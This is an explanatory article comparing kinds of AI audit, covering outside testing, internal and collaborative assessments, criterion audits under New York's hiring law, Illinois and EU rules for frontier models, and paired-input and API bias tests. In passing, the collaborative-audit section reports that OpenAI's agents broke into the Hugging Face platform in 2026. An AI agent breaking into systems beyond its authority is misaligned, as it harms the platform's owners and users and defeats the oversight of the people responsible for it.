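# Adversarial Testing, Internal Assessment and Collaborative Audits as Alternatives to Formal External Audit of AI Systems

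## Four ways of examining an AI system

Strictly speaking, an AI audit is an examination by an independent outsider who has access to the system, checks it against published requirements and gives a verdict. Most scrutiny of AI systems is looser. Journalists and researchers test products without the company's help. Developers test their own systems before release. They also invite outside teams to work with them on negotiated terms. These practices are used both for decision tools, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. People call nearly all of them "auditing", so when a company announces that its system has passed an audit, it is hard to know what has been established.

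### Two origins of the word

In a financial audit, an accountant from outside the company examines its books and gives an opinion on whether its financial statements are accurate. Investors and lenders, who don't see the books, can then rely on the statements. Accountants call this service to outsiders assurance. Audits have long been used outside finance too. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit in general terms, as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and comparing it with a set of requirements, the audit criteria. The organisation being audited is the auditee. Proposals for mandatory AI audits usually start from this model. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025), for example, draws on financial auditing to argue for government-mandated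 audits by professional auditors.

A second ancestor of the AI audit is the audit study, which has little to do with accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran these field experiments to detect racial discrimination by landlords and sellers. In a later version, researchers mail employers matched résumés that differ only in a cue such as the applicant's name. In the best-known example, described in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, and the Black applicants got markedly fewer callbacks. They ran the study without the employers' knowledge or consent and without examining their files.

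Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed using this method to study internet platforms. They noted a large difference from the housing studies, which estimated discrimination across a whole market rather than by particular landlords. A study of an algorithm usually singles out one company's product.

The word "audit" therefore came to AI from two fields with opposite assumptions about access. An accountant sees the books, while a tester who sends out matched résumés sees only what any applicant would see. Vecchione and colleagues found that by 2021 people were applying "algorithmic audit" to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including plain accuracy tests and attempts at reverse engineering. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a scan of the field, listed 438 people and 189 organisations working in or near it. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute,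 one of the experts interviewed for the scan, said that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point."

### The range

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of activity that are called audits. Most of the researchers worked at BABL AI, a firm that audits hiring software, so they have a stake in how these categories are defined, but their classification is useful and holds up well.

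*Outside testing*, at one end of the range, is pressure-testing by journalists and civil society groups that have no direct access to the system. The news organisation ProPublica tested a score, sold by the company Northpointe, that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It showed that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

In an *internal assessment*, the developer's own staff evaluate the system, mostly before release. Amazon dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. News outlets reported the case in 2018, which is rare for an internal review.

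In a *collaborative audit*, an outside team works with the developer, without full safeguards against conflicts of interest. The researchers Wilson and Mislove, for example, examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, while working as its contractors. A more recent case was similar in some ways. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices.

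The fourth kind is the external audit with both access and robust safeguards, which Lam and colleagues also call a *compliance audit*. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of roughly this kind every year for automated hiring tools. Lam and colleagues' version, the "criterion audit", ends in a public statement of whether the system has met each requirement. They distinguish it from a risk assessment, which naturally produces an open-ended list of things that might go wrong.

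Lam and colleagues classify an assessment by outside contractors a company has hired as self-assessment if no strong safeguards are in place. By that definition, many collaborative audits are much closer to internal assessment than the presence of outsiders would suggest.

### What separates the four

Six features account for most of the differences among the four approaches. The first is who does the assessing. The second is who pays, though this is less decisive than it may seem. Financial auditors take fees from the companies they audit, and Lam and colleagues accept the same arrangement for AI auditors if there are real protections, such as a ban on selling the client other services and legal liability for false assurance. The fee still creates a conflict of interest that someone has to manage.

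Access ranges from black-box access (sending inputs and seeing outputs) to unrestricted access to the developer's systems and files. Assessors with more access tend to be less independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that a company's statements about its own model draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders without conflicts of interest often cannot see enough to judge the risk. It adds that most third-party assessment of the most capable models still relies on public information and public products.

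The methods also differ in whether the criteria are set beforehand. An auditor who works from set criteria can give a verdict that another auditor could reproduce, while a tester who starts without them can find a harm that nobody had thought of.

Timing matters because problems found before release are easier to fix, but some harms appear only once people use the system. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) distinguish work done before deployment, after it, and during a restricted rollout while the developer is still redesigning the product.

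The last feature is publication, which perhaps matters most in practice. Companies seldom release internal results. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders usually get confidential access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. HireVue, another seller of candidate-screening software, put the final report of an audit it had commissioned behind a non-disclosure agreement.

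The table gives the typical arrangement for each kind. Real cases stray from it, collaborative audits most of all.

| | Outside testing | Internal assessment | Collaborative audit | Compliance audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Journalists, academics, civil society | The developer's staff | An invited outside team | An independent auditor |
| Who pays | The testers or their funders | The developer | Varies; often the developer | Often the auditee, under conflict-of-interest rules |
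| Access | What any user or member of the public can get | Potentially everything | Whatever the two sides negotiate | Formal access, enough to judge each criterion |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Testers choose their own, if any | Sometimes, by the company | Sometimes, by agreement | Yes, and public |
| When | After release | Mainly before release | Before or after | When the law or standard says, often at intervals |
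| What comes out | Whatever the testers decide to publish | Whatever the company decides to publish | Often subject to the company's consent or review | At least the verdict and the criteria |

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, reduces much of this to two scales, independence and scope. Scope runs from open exploration of whatever might go wrong to a single measurement against a defined benchmark. The two scales vary somewhat separately, so a company can run a very precise test on itself and a newspaper can do an open-ended search for problems.

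### First, second and third parties

Some of the literature uses a different set of terms, borrowed from quality management. In ISO's usage, a first-party audit is one that an organisation conducts on itself or commissions on its own behalf. A second-party audit comes from someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer checking a supplier. A third-party audit comes from an independent certifier or regulator. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) stays close to this usage, giving as an example of a second party a public body that is buying an AI product and wants to know whether it is biased.

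Much of the AI literature has changed the meaning of "second party." In *Who Audits the Auditors?* and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the second party is a contractor working for the developer, and only people with no contract with the developer count as third parties. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) extends "second party" to include a different team inside the same company.

The meaning of "external" also varies. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call auditors external if the organisation hires them and third-party if it does not. Birhane and colleagues class any auditor under contract with the company as internal, even the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires for the largest online platforms. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "external" for certifiers, audit firms, academics and civil society alike.

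When a vendor of hiring software pays a consultancy to test its product, sources disagree on what to call the test. ISO's wording makes it a first-party audit if the consultancy is acting on the vendor's behalf. *Who Audits the Auditors?* would class it as a second-party audit, Cen and Alur as an external audit, Birhane and colleagues as an internal audit, and Lam and colleagues as self-assessment unless strong safeguards are in place. The vendor will be tempted to call it a third-party audit. Pymetrics did roughly this when it promoted a study as a third-party audit, although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers in the field signed an open letter objecting. Raji and colleagues admit that the terms are uncertain and advise looking at the institutional arrangements instead. This seems right, because questions such as who picked the assessor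 and who could block the report can be answered.

### Does testing without access count as an audit?

Raji and colleagues credit journalists, academics and non-profits with some of the most important discoveries of algorithmic harm. They also write that such work is "not conventionally considered audits". Lam and colleagues agree, because an audit needs formal access to the system and, more fundamentally, has a different public role. An audit is supposed to give people justified comfort, whereas outside testing exposes a flaw so that the company must fix it or face the public. They also observe that journalists mostly call their work "analyses" and "investigations", while academics cite the results as exemplary audits.

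Birhane and colleagues, by contrast, define an audit broadly, as any independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as the aim. This includes journalism. Under this definition, they excluded studies of fairness in the abstract, with no concrete system in view, from their review of academic work, which still left 341 audit studies from 2018 to 2022. Raji is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is hardly one between rival groups of researchers.

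People disagree about what counts as an audit partly because of the word's history. Auditors in accounting conventionally have inside access, but the housing testers of the 1970s had none and still called their work auditing. Usage still varies. Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms, calls testing without such access "adversarial audits" (*Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide*, 2023). *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) counts black-box testing by outside researchers as auditing. Brundage and colleagues reserve their term "frontier AI auditing" for third-party work with deep access to non-public information.

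The narrow usage is better when a reader has to decide what to rely on, because "audited" sounds like a verdict, and an outside test that finds nothing is not one. But outsiders could lose standing under this usage. Birhane and colleagues point out that auditors without a contract already struggle to get information and risk retaliation from the companies they study. A law that reserves rights for "auditors" in the narrow sense would not help them. "Outside testing" describes their work more plainly and doesn't imply a verdict.

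### Three kinds of claim

An assessment, whatever it is called, can support three different claims: that a failure exists, that it happens at a certain rate, or that a system meets a requirement. Bogen's list of the goals of assessment separates these claims, and many arguments about AI audits come from confusing them.

One solid example is enough to show that a failure exists. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU answered that 80% was the default. Neither reply disputed that the false matches occurred. The two sides were arguing about how often police officers would get such matches with the settings they actually use, which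 the test could not measure.

A claim about how often a system fails needs a sample that resembles real use and a count of successes as well as failures. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of YouTube, where one strange recommendation might appear for any number of reasons and becomes a public problem only if it belongs to a widespread pattern. Even if 300 randomly chosen tests turn up no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A rate also applies only to the stage at which it was measured. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Most of the studies stopped at the callback, and only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

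The third claim needs a requirement with a threshold that a system can meet or miss. Suppose a screening tool advances 30% of men and 20% of women. The ratio is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so the tool falls short. But if those rates come from only 100 men and 100 women, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, such a gap would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

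Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit explicitly as a statistical test of this sort. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the tool complies, and decides how strong the evidence must be to overturn it. That choice sets how often the auditor will fail a sound tool or pass a bad one. The presumption also determines who carries the burden of proof, which is as much a legal matter as a statistical one.

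A system can meet a requirement and still fail in ways the requirement doesn't cover. In a 2025 talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen called New York's hiring law excellent for comparing organisations on one bias metric but poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination.

### Where red teaming fits

Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail, is a technique that any of the four can use, although it often appears in lists beside audits and assessments as if it were a separate kind of examination. A hobbyist can red-team a public chatbot, developers do it before release, and invited specialists do it under contract. A compliance audit could also include it if its criteria required it.

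The purpose of red teaming also varies. Bogen separates red teaming that looks for unforeseen harms, which needs a wide mix of people who are free to choose how they test, from red teaming that tests whether a particular safeguard holds, which may need specialists, a fixed protocol and an agreed definition of failure. The first kind mostly yields examples, so it supports claims that a failure exists. A fixed protocol can also produce a failure rate, provided the testers record every attempt, including unsuccessful ones. A company can truthfully report that it has red-teamed a model after doing either kind, and a law that requires only "red teaming" leaves the choice to the company.

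## Compliance audits and what a pass means

In a compliance audit, the company does not have that choice, at least in principle, because a law or standard sets the requirements. Lam and colleagues describe in detail a procedure for such audits, which their firm has applied to hiring tools since 2022.

### The criterion audit

In a criterion audit, a system must satisfy every criterion to comply, and each criterion must be a condition that an auditor can observe or verify. For example, a rule could require the company to disclose certain figures for every demographic group, since an auditor can check whether the figures are there. "The tool shall be fair" wouldn't qualify, because two competent auditors could look at the same evidence and disagree. Lam and colleagues also want auditors to have accredited training, but this is still mostly an aspiration, and they concede that people who audit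 algorithms largely learn on the job.

Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants. The auditor first uses a questionnaire or a few interviews to establish what the tool does, who uses it and whether anyone has tested it for bias. The vendor then submits documents for each criterion, such as a report of its bias tests or the charter of the committee that oversees the tool. The auditor reads them, asks for more where they are inadequate, and forms a preliminary opinion.

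The auditor then verifies that the evidence is genuine, for example by reading message logs or watching the vendor's staff redo a calculation during an interview. The auditor's opinion becomes final only after this verification.

The auditor publishes a report that gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The vendor may see a draft first, but only to correct factual errors and significant omissions. The report can also give the level of assurance. "Reasonable" assurance is a positive opinion backed by extensive checking, while "limited" assurance means the auditor did less work and noticed nothing wrong. Finally, the system gets a certificate recording whether it passed the audit against that particular law or standard.

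### Who runs the tests

In this procedure, the company tests its own system and the auditor judges the quality of the testing, so the auditor never has to run the software. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification. The alternative is direct assessment, in which the auditor gets access to the model and tests it, or interviews the people the system affects.

There are two arguments for indirect verification, in which auditors check a company's tests instead of running their own. The first is that it is efficient, which matters when a company runs dozens or hundreds of algorithms and already has staff who test them. The second is that it protects independence, because auditors may find it hard to judge their own testing impartially. Financial auditors similarly don't prepare the accounts they examine.

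When the auditor checks a company's own tests, there is a greater risk of rubber-stamping, where the auditor approves the paperwork without probing it. Lam and colleagues accept that direct assessment may guard against this better, but the risk seems larger than they allow. A company that runs its own tests also picks the data, the period and the definition of a "selected" candidate, and it can try several combinations and submit the most flattering one. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls this "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with scientists who rerun an analysis until they get the result they want. An auditor who watches a vendor redo its calculation will catch an invented number but not a convenient dataset. Lam and colleagues do ask the company to justify such choices, for instance whether "selected" should mean getting an interview or getting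 the job, but a lot then depends on how hard the auditor challenges its reasons.

The EU's AI Act also uses indirect verification. It requires a "conformity assessment" for systems it classes as high-risk. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) explains that for some uses a "notified body", an outside certifier approved by a member state, must audit the documentation. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring, the Act lets the provider do the assessment alone, which makes it an internal assessment, whatever its legal effect.

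### What New York's hiring law asks for

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt to put compliance audits of AI into practice. Since July 2023, employers and employment agencies may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year, a summary of the audit is public, and candidates have been told that the tool is in use. The auditor cannot have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in a company that builds, distributes or uses it.

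The one thing the audit must contain is a set of statistics by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects people, the auditor takes each group's selection rate, the share of its members who advance, and computes an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

This is the ratio that the four-fifths rule compares with 0.8.

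Many tools give applicants a score and leave the selecting to a recruiter. For these, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This measure can hide bias. If half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. The published ratio would still be 1 if the recruiter called only the top 20 scorers and 18 of them were men. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) of the firm Holistic AI, in *Local Law 144*, found that the measure underestimated bias in a series of theoretical examples and could do the same on data from a real recruitment system. They also found the measure in an earlier draft of the rules, which compared the groups' average scores, unreliable.

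The law's largest omission is that it sets no passing threshold. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the impact ratios need not reach 0.8 or any other value, so a tool with terrible figures meets the law if the employer publishes them, though the employer might still be breaking other laws against discrimination. The law also doesn't require anyone to fix a bias that the audit reveals. The required statistics don't cover age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research on how the city wrote its rules and connect this gap to industry lobbying.

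Cen and Alur note that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules require historical data from real use of the tool, but in some circumstances that data can come from other employers, so a company may publish an audit that describes how the tool treated another employer's applicants.

### The criteria that one auditor added

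Lam and colleagues don't think statistics alone are enough, so only eight of the 14 criteria they wrote for this law concern statistics. Under these criteria, the company has to define the tool, describe its data, say what counts as a positive outcome, disclose the impact ratios and, for selection tools, test whether the differences between groups are statistically significant.

Three more criteria concern governance. A person or body in the company must be accountable for the risk of biased outcomes and have clearly defined duties, and the company must show that they have carried out those duties. A purely advisory committee might not be enough, because a sub-criterion requires influence over product changes. The last three criteria require a risk assessment that identifies the relevant risks of bias and evaluates them properly.

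The law doesn't mention governance or risk assessment. Lam and colleagues added them because a ratio can be correct and still measure the wrong thing. In their example, a hiring tool displays candidates in pages, and recruiters mostly contact people on the first page. Applicants therefore need to reach page one, but an impact ratio based on another outcome could look fine even if the tool places one group on page three. An auditor who has read a decent risk assessment will know to ask about this.

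The argument is good, but these are one firm's additions, and another auditor could leave them all out and still produce a valid bias audit. Two employers can each truthfully report an "independent bias audit under Local Law 144" even if one employer's auditor examined the company's whole approach to bias and the other's checked only the arithmetic behind the impact ratios.

### How many employers complied

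*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and recorded what the search was like for a job applicant. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The study could not establish that violation was widespread, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer with no report on its website may be breaking the law, may have decided that a recruiter always has the final say, or may have no such tool. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell compliance from violation.

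Other counts were also low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites earlier research that found only nineteen audits linked to the law in its first six months. Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six, then spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking through employers' careers pages, auditors' websites and search engine results. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The city had no public register, and some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

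The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Gerchick and colleagues compare this with an industry estimate that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap suggests possible noncompliance but is not a violation rate, since much of that software may fall outside the law's definition and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

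Officials had more power to investigate but did little better. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the department found one case of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 among the same companies. According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use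 of AI nor posted an audit.

The audit results that employers published were mostly favorable. Gerchick and colleagues report that the *Null Compliance* study collected 13 distinct audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. However, employers with low ratios had good reason not to publish them, because doing so could attract a lawsuit, while not publishing carried only a small chance of a penalty that starts at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). The 96% figure therefore describes only the employers who published and should not be applied to hiring tools in general.

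Missing data make the figures even less reliable. The published ratios leave out the many applicants whose sex or race is not on record. If those applicants fared differently from the rest, the true ratio could be well above or below the reported one. Gerchick and colleagues worked through the possible effects and concluded that the tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule.

### What a pass establishes

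Passing a criterion audit means that the system met every criterion, based on the evidence the auditor saw. With indirect verification, most of that evidence came from the company. The result also applies only to the system as it was during the audit, and a vendor can retrain a model a week later. New York requires a new audit every year, which limits how outdated a result can get, but software can change a lot in that time.

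A hiring tool could also pass because it selects every race and sex at equal rates, yet still screen out people with a speech impediment. Conversely, under Lam and colleagues' criteria, a tool that treats everyone equally would fail if nobody in the company were formally accountable for bias. Readers need to know which criterion a system missed before concluding that it harms anyone.

Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so a tool cannot pass or fail a bias audit under the law. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found news reports from 2023 that described the law as making companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". An employer who announces that its tool "passed" a New York bias audit is relying on a standard that the auditor or the employer chose.

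A financial auditor issues one of four types of opinion, each with a defined meaning. In one of these, the disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion and explains why. Lam and colleagues find no widely accepted equivalent in AI auditing. The closest is in the rules for audits of very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, where the outcome is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". They warn that without such definitions, even a simple pass or fail may be hard to interpret.

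### The audit-washing objection

Some critics think a weak audit is worse than none. "Audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, means using an inadequate audit to claim credit for good conduct. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that such an audit is at best meaningless, and at worst distracts from or even excuses the harm it should have prevented.

The paper gives an example from privacy regulation. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get regular outside assessments, which measure the company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance. During the period it covered, courts ruled against Google several times, and some of those rulings suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessor may have correctly measured Google against its own goals,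 but those goals were the wrong standard.

Facebook's civil rights audit failed in a different way. The company, now called Meta, commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors were willing to criticise their client, and their final report in 2020 was scathing. But they had no predetermined standard to apply, and nothing obliged the company to act. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said it would not make every change they called for.

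Supporters of criterion audits reply that public criteria make weak audits visible, because outsiders can read what the auditor checked, compare audits and point out the gaps. Without public criteria, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company, and then someone has to check the auditor. Lam and colleagues take this point from the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called it the "regress of mistrust". Something similar happened in New York, where state auditors checked a city department that was supposed to check employers, who had hired auditors to check their software.

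The New York evidence partly supports the reply. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise missing data, unclear grouping of results and questionable use of test data because the law had made the reports public. They recommend a central repository, a standard format and a rule that old audits stay available. But this work took researchers hundreds of hours. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study by Cornell University, the institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports that concluded job seekers can't be expected to find the notices and audits or use them.

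Publishing the criteria also lets readers spot weak ones, but they usually can't see how carefully the auditor checked that the company met them, which is the stage where rubber-stamping happens. Commercial pressure makes this worse. Lam and colleagues say that almost nothing stops auditors from making their audits as easy as possible to pass, and that companies can shop around for a favourable opinion. An auditor who sets stricter rules for itself than the law does takes a business risk. Their account is more credible because they are describing their own trade.

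So the reply works when someone competent, such as a regulator, a large customer or a court, reads the reports and can act on a bad one. In New York, the reports had competent readers, mostly academics and campaigners, but the regulator was largely absent.

### Rules and promises for general-purpose models

A hiring tool does one job, and people have argued for decades about how to measure discrimination in hiring. General-purpose models have no measure equivalent to the impact ratio. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests of AI systems that measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement on the main risks. Lawmakers have responded by asking auditors to examine how companies manage risk, and have said much less about how models must behave.

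In July 2026, Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to put safety duties on developers of the most capable models, and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, starting on 1 January 2028.

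Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it protects the model's weights from theft.

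The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with its own framework. The Illinois Act requires thresholds but doesn't say how strict they should be, so a company could write a lax framework, follow it and pass the audit. Google's privacy assessment had the same flaw. The Illinois audit is better in that the framework is public, so outsiders can at least criticise a lax one, and a company that breaks its framework faces a penalty. A bad audit in Illinois would be evidence of a violation, unlike a bad impact ratio in New York.

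The safeguards written into the Act are fairly strong. The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, although the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the company advice. The report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

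Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company chooses what to redact, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials also get the redacted version, which will make it harder for them to judge the auditor's work. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

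The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model for large-scale risks, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The outside evaluators test the model and report their findings, and the EU's AI Office judges compliance. This is closer to commissioned testing than to a compliance audit, but the evaluators examine the model itself, which the Illinois auditor need not do.

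At the federal level, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. The company sets up controls to monitor its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them again, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

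The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

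Oddly, the auditors are to be in place a month before the standards for the controls they will assess. The companies will write those standards themselves. Perhaps the auditors will help draft them, but then they would be judging their own work.

According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gaps are real. A company could hire the consultancy that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and send the report only to its own board, and still say it had kept its promise.

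## Testing by outsiders without the company's cooperation

Outside testers work with what a system shows its users and the information about it in public records. Eticas, which has tested a Spanish police tool, two social media platforms and three ride-hailing apps, advises testers to identify these sources before choosing a method. The six main methods differ considerably in what they measure and how their results can mislead.

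### Paired inputs

A paired test applies the economists' matched-résumé method to software. The tester gives the system pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute and counts how often the outcomes differ.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of fictitious applicants for each of 6,006 real US job postings, or 24,024 pairs in all. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

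Most pairs carry no information, because the model gives both applicants the same answer. The evidence lies in the pairs where the answers differ. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the white-named applicant advanced in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain such a split, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the two counts, b and c:

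(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

If names made no difference, a value above 3.84 would turn up about one time in twenty, and a value of 186 practically never.

By contrast, nine of the 13 newer models favoured the Black-named applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those gaps are small enough to be due to chance in a test of so many models. The other four showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias favoured women.

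The way a question is asked can distort a paired test. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for judgments in six formats, including a pass/fail decision, a numerical score and a choice between two résumés. They tested their own screening system, so the study is relevant here mainly for what it shows about measurement. Scores generally picked up differences in qualifications better than pass/fail decisions did. When a model chose between two résumés, their order affected its choice, which a careless tester could mistake for a preference between the applicants. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias from names, and they cite another experiment in which order effects and ties were about as large as the demographic effects it measured.

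Gao and colleagues avoided the order problem by showing the models one applicant at a time. But they used a single fixed prompt, accepted only one-word answers and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the newest OpenAI models. An employer's software might do none of this, so the 2.12-point figure measures a model's answers to one prompt, not the bias of any hiring product.

### Queries through a public interface

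Gao and colleagues accessed the models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which companies offer so that customers' programs can send inputs and receive outputs. Testers can also use an API to run a simpler test, in which they collect items with known correct answers, submit them and compare the error rates for different groups.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, did this with three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They first had to build a test set, because the existing ones contained so few darker-skinned people. In one US government benchmark, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the subjects. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale. In April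 and May 2017 they sent the portraits to Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company, and got these error rates:

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A company that quoted only the last column could have called its product about 90% accurate. A breakdown by skin type alone would also have hidden how well Face++ did on darker-skinned men.

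Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poorer photographs could explain the difference in error rates, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and vary less in pose, and nearly all the Europeans had lighter skin. They looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of good, consistent quality and showed people of both lighter and darker skin. The error rates were still between 24% and 36% for darker-skinned women, and never exceeded 1.6% for lighter-skinned people of either sex. Only 91 of the South Africans had lighter skin, so the low rates are imprecise, but the gap is much too wide for that imprecision to explain.

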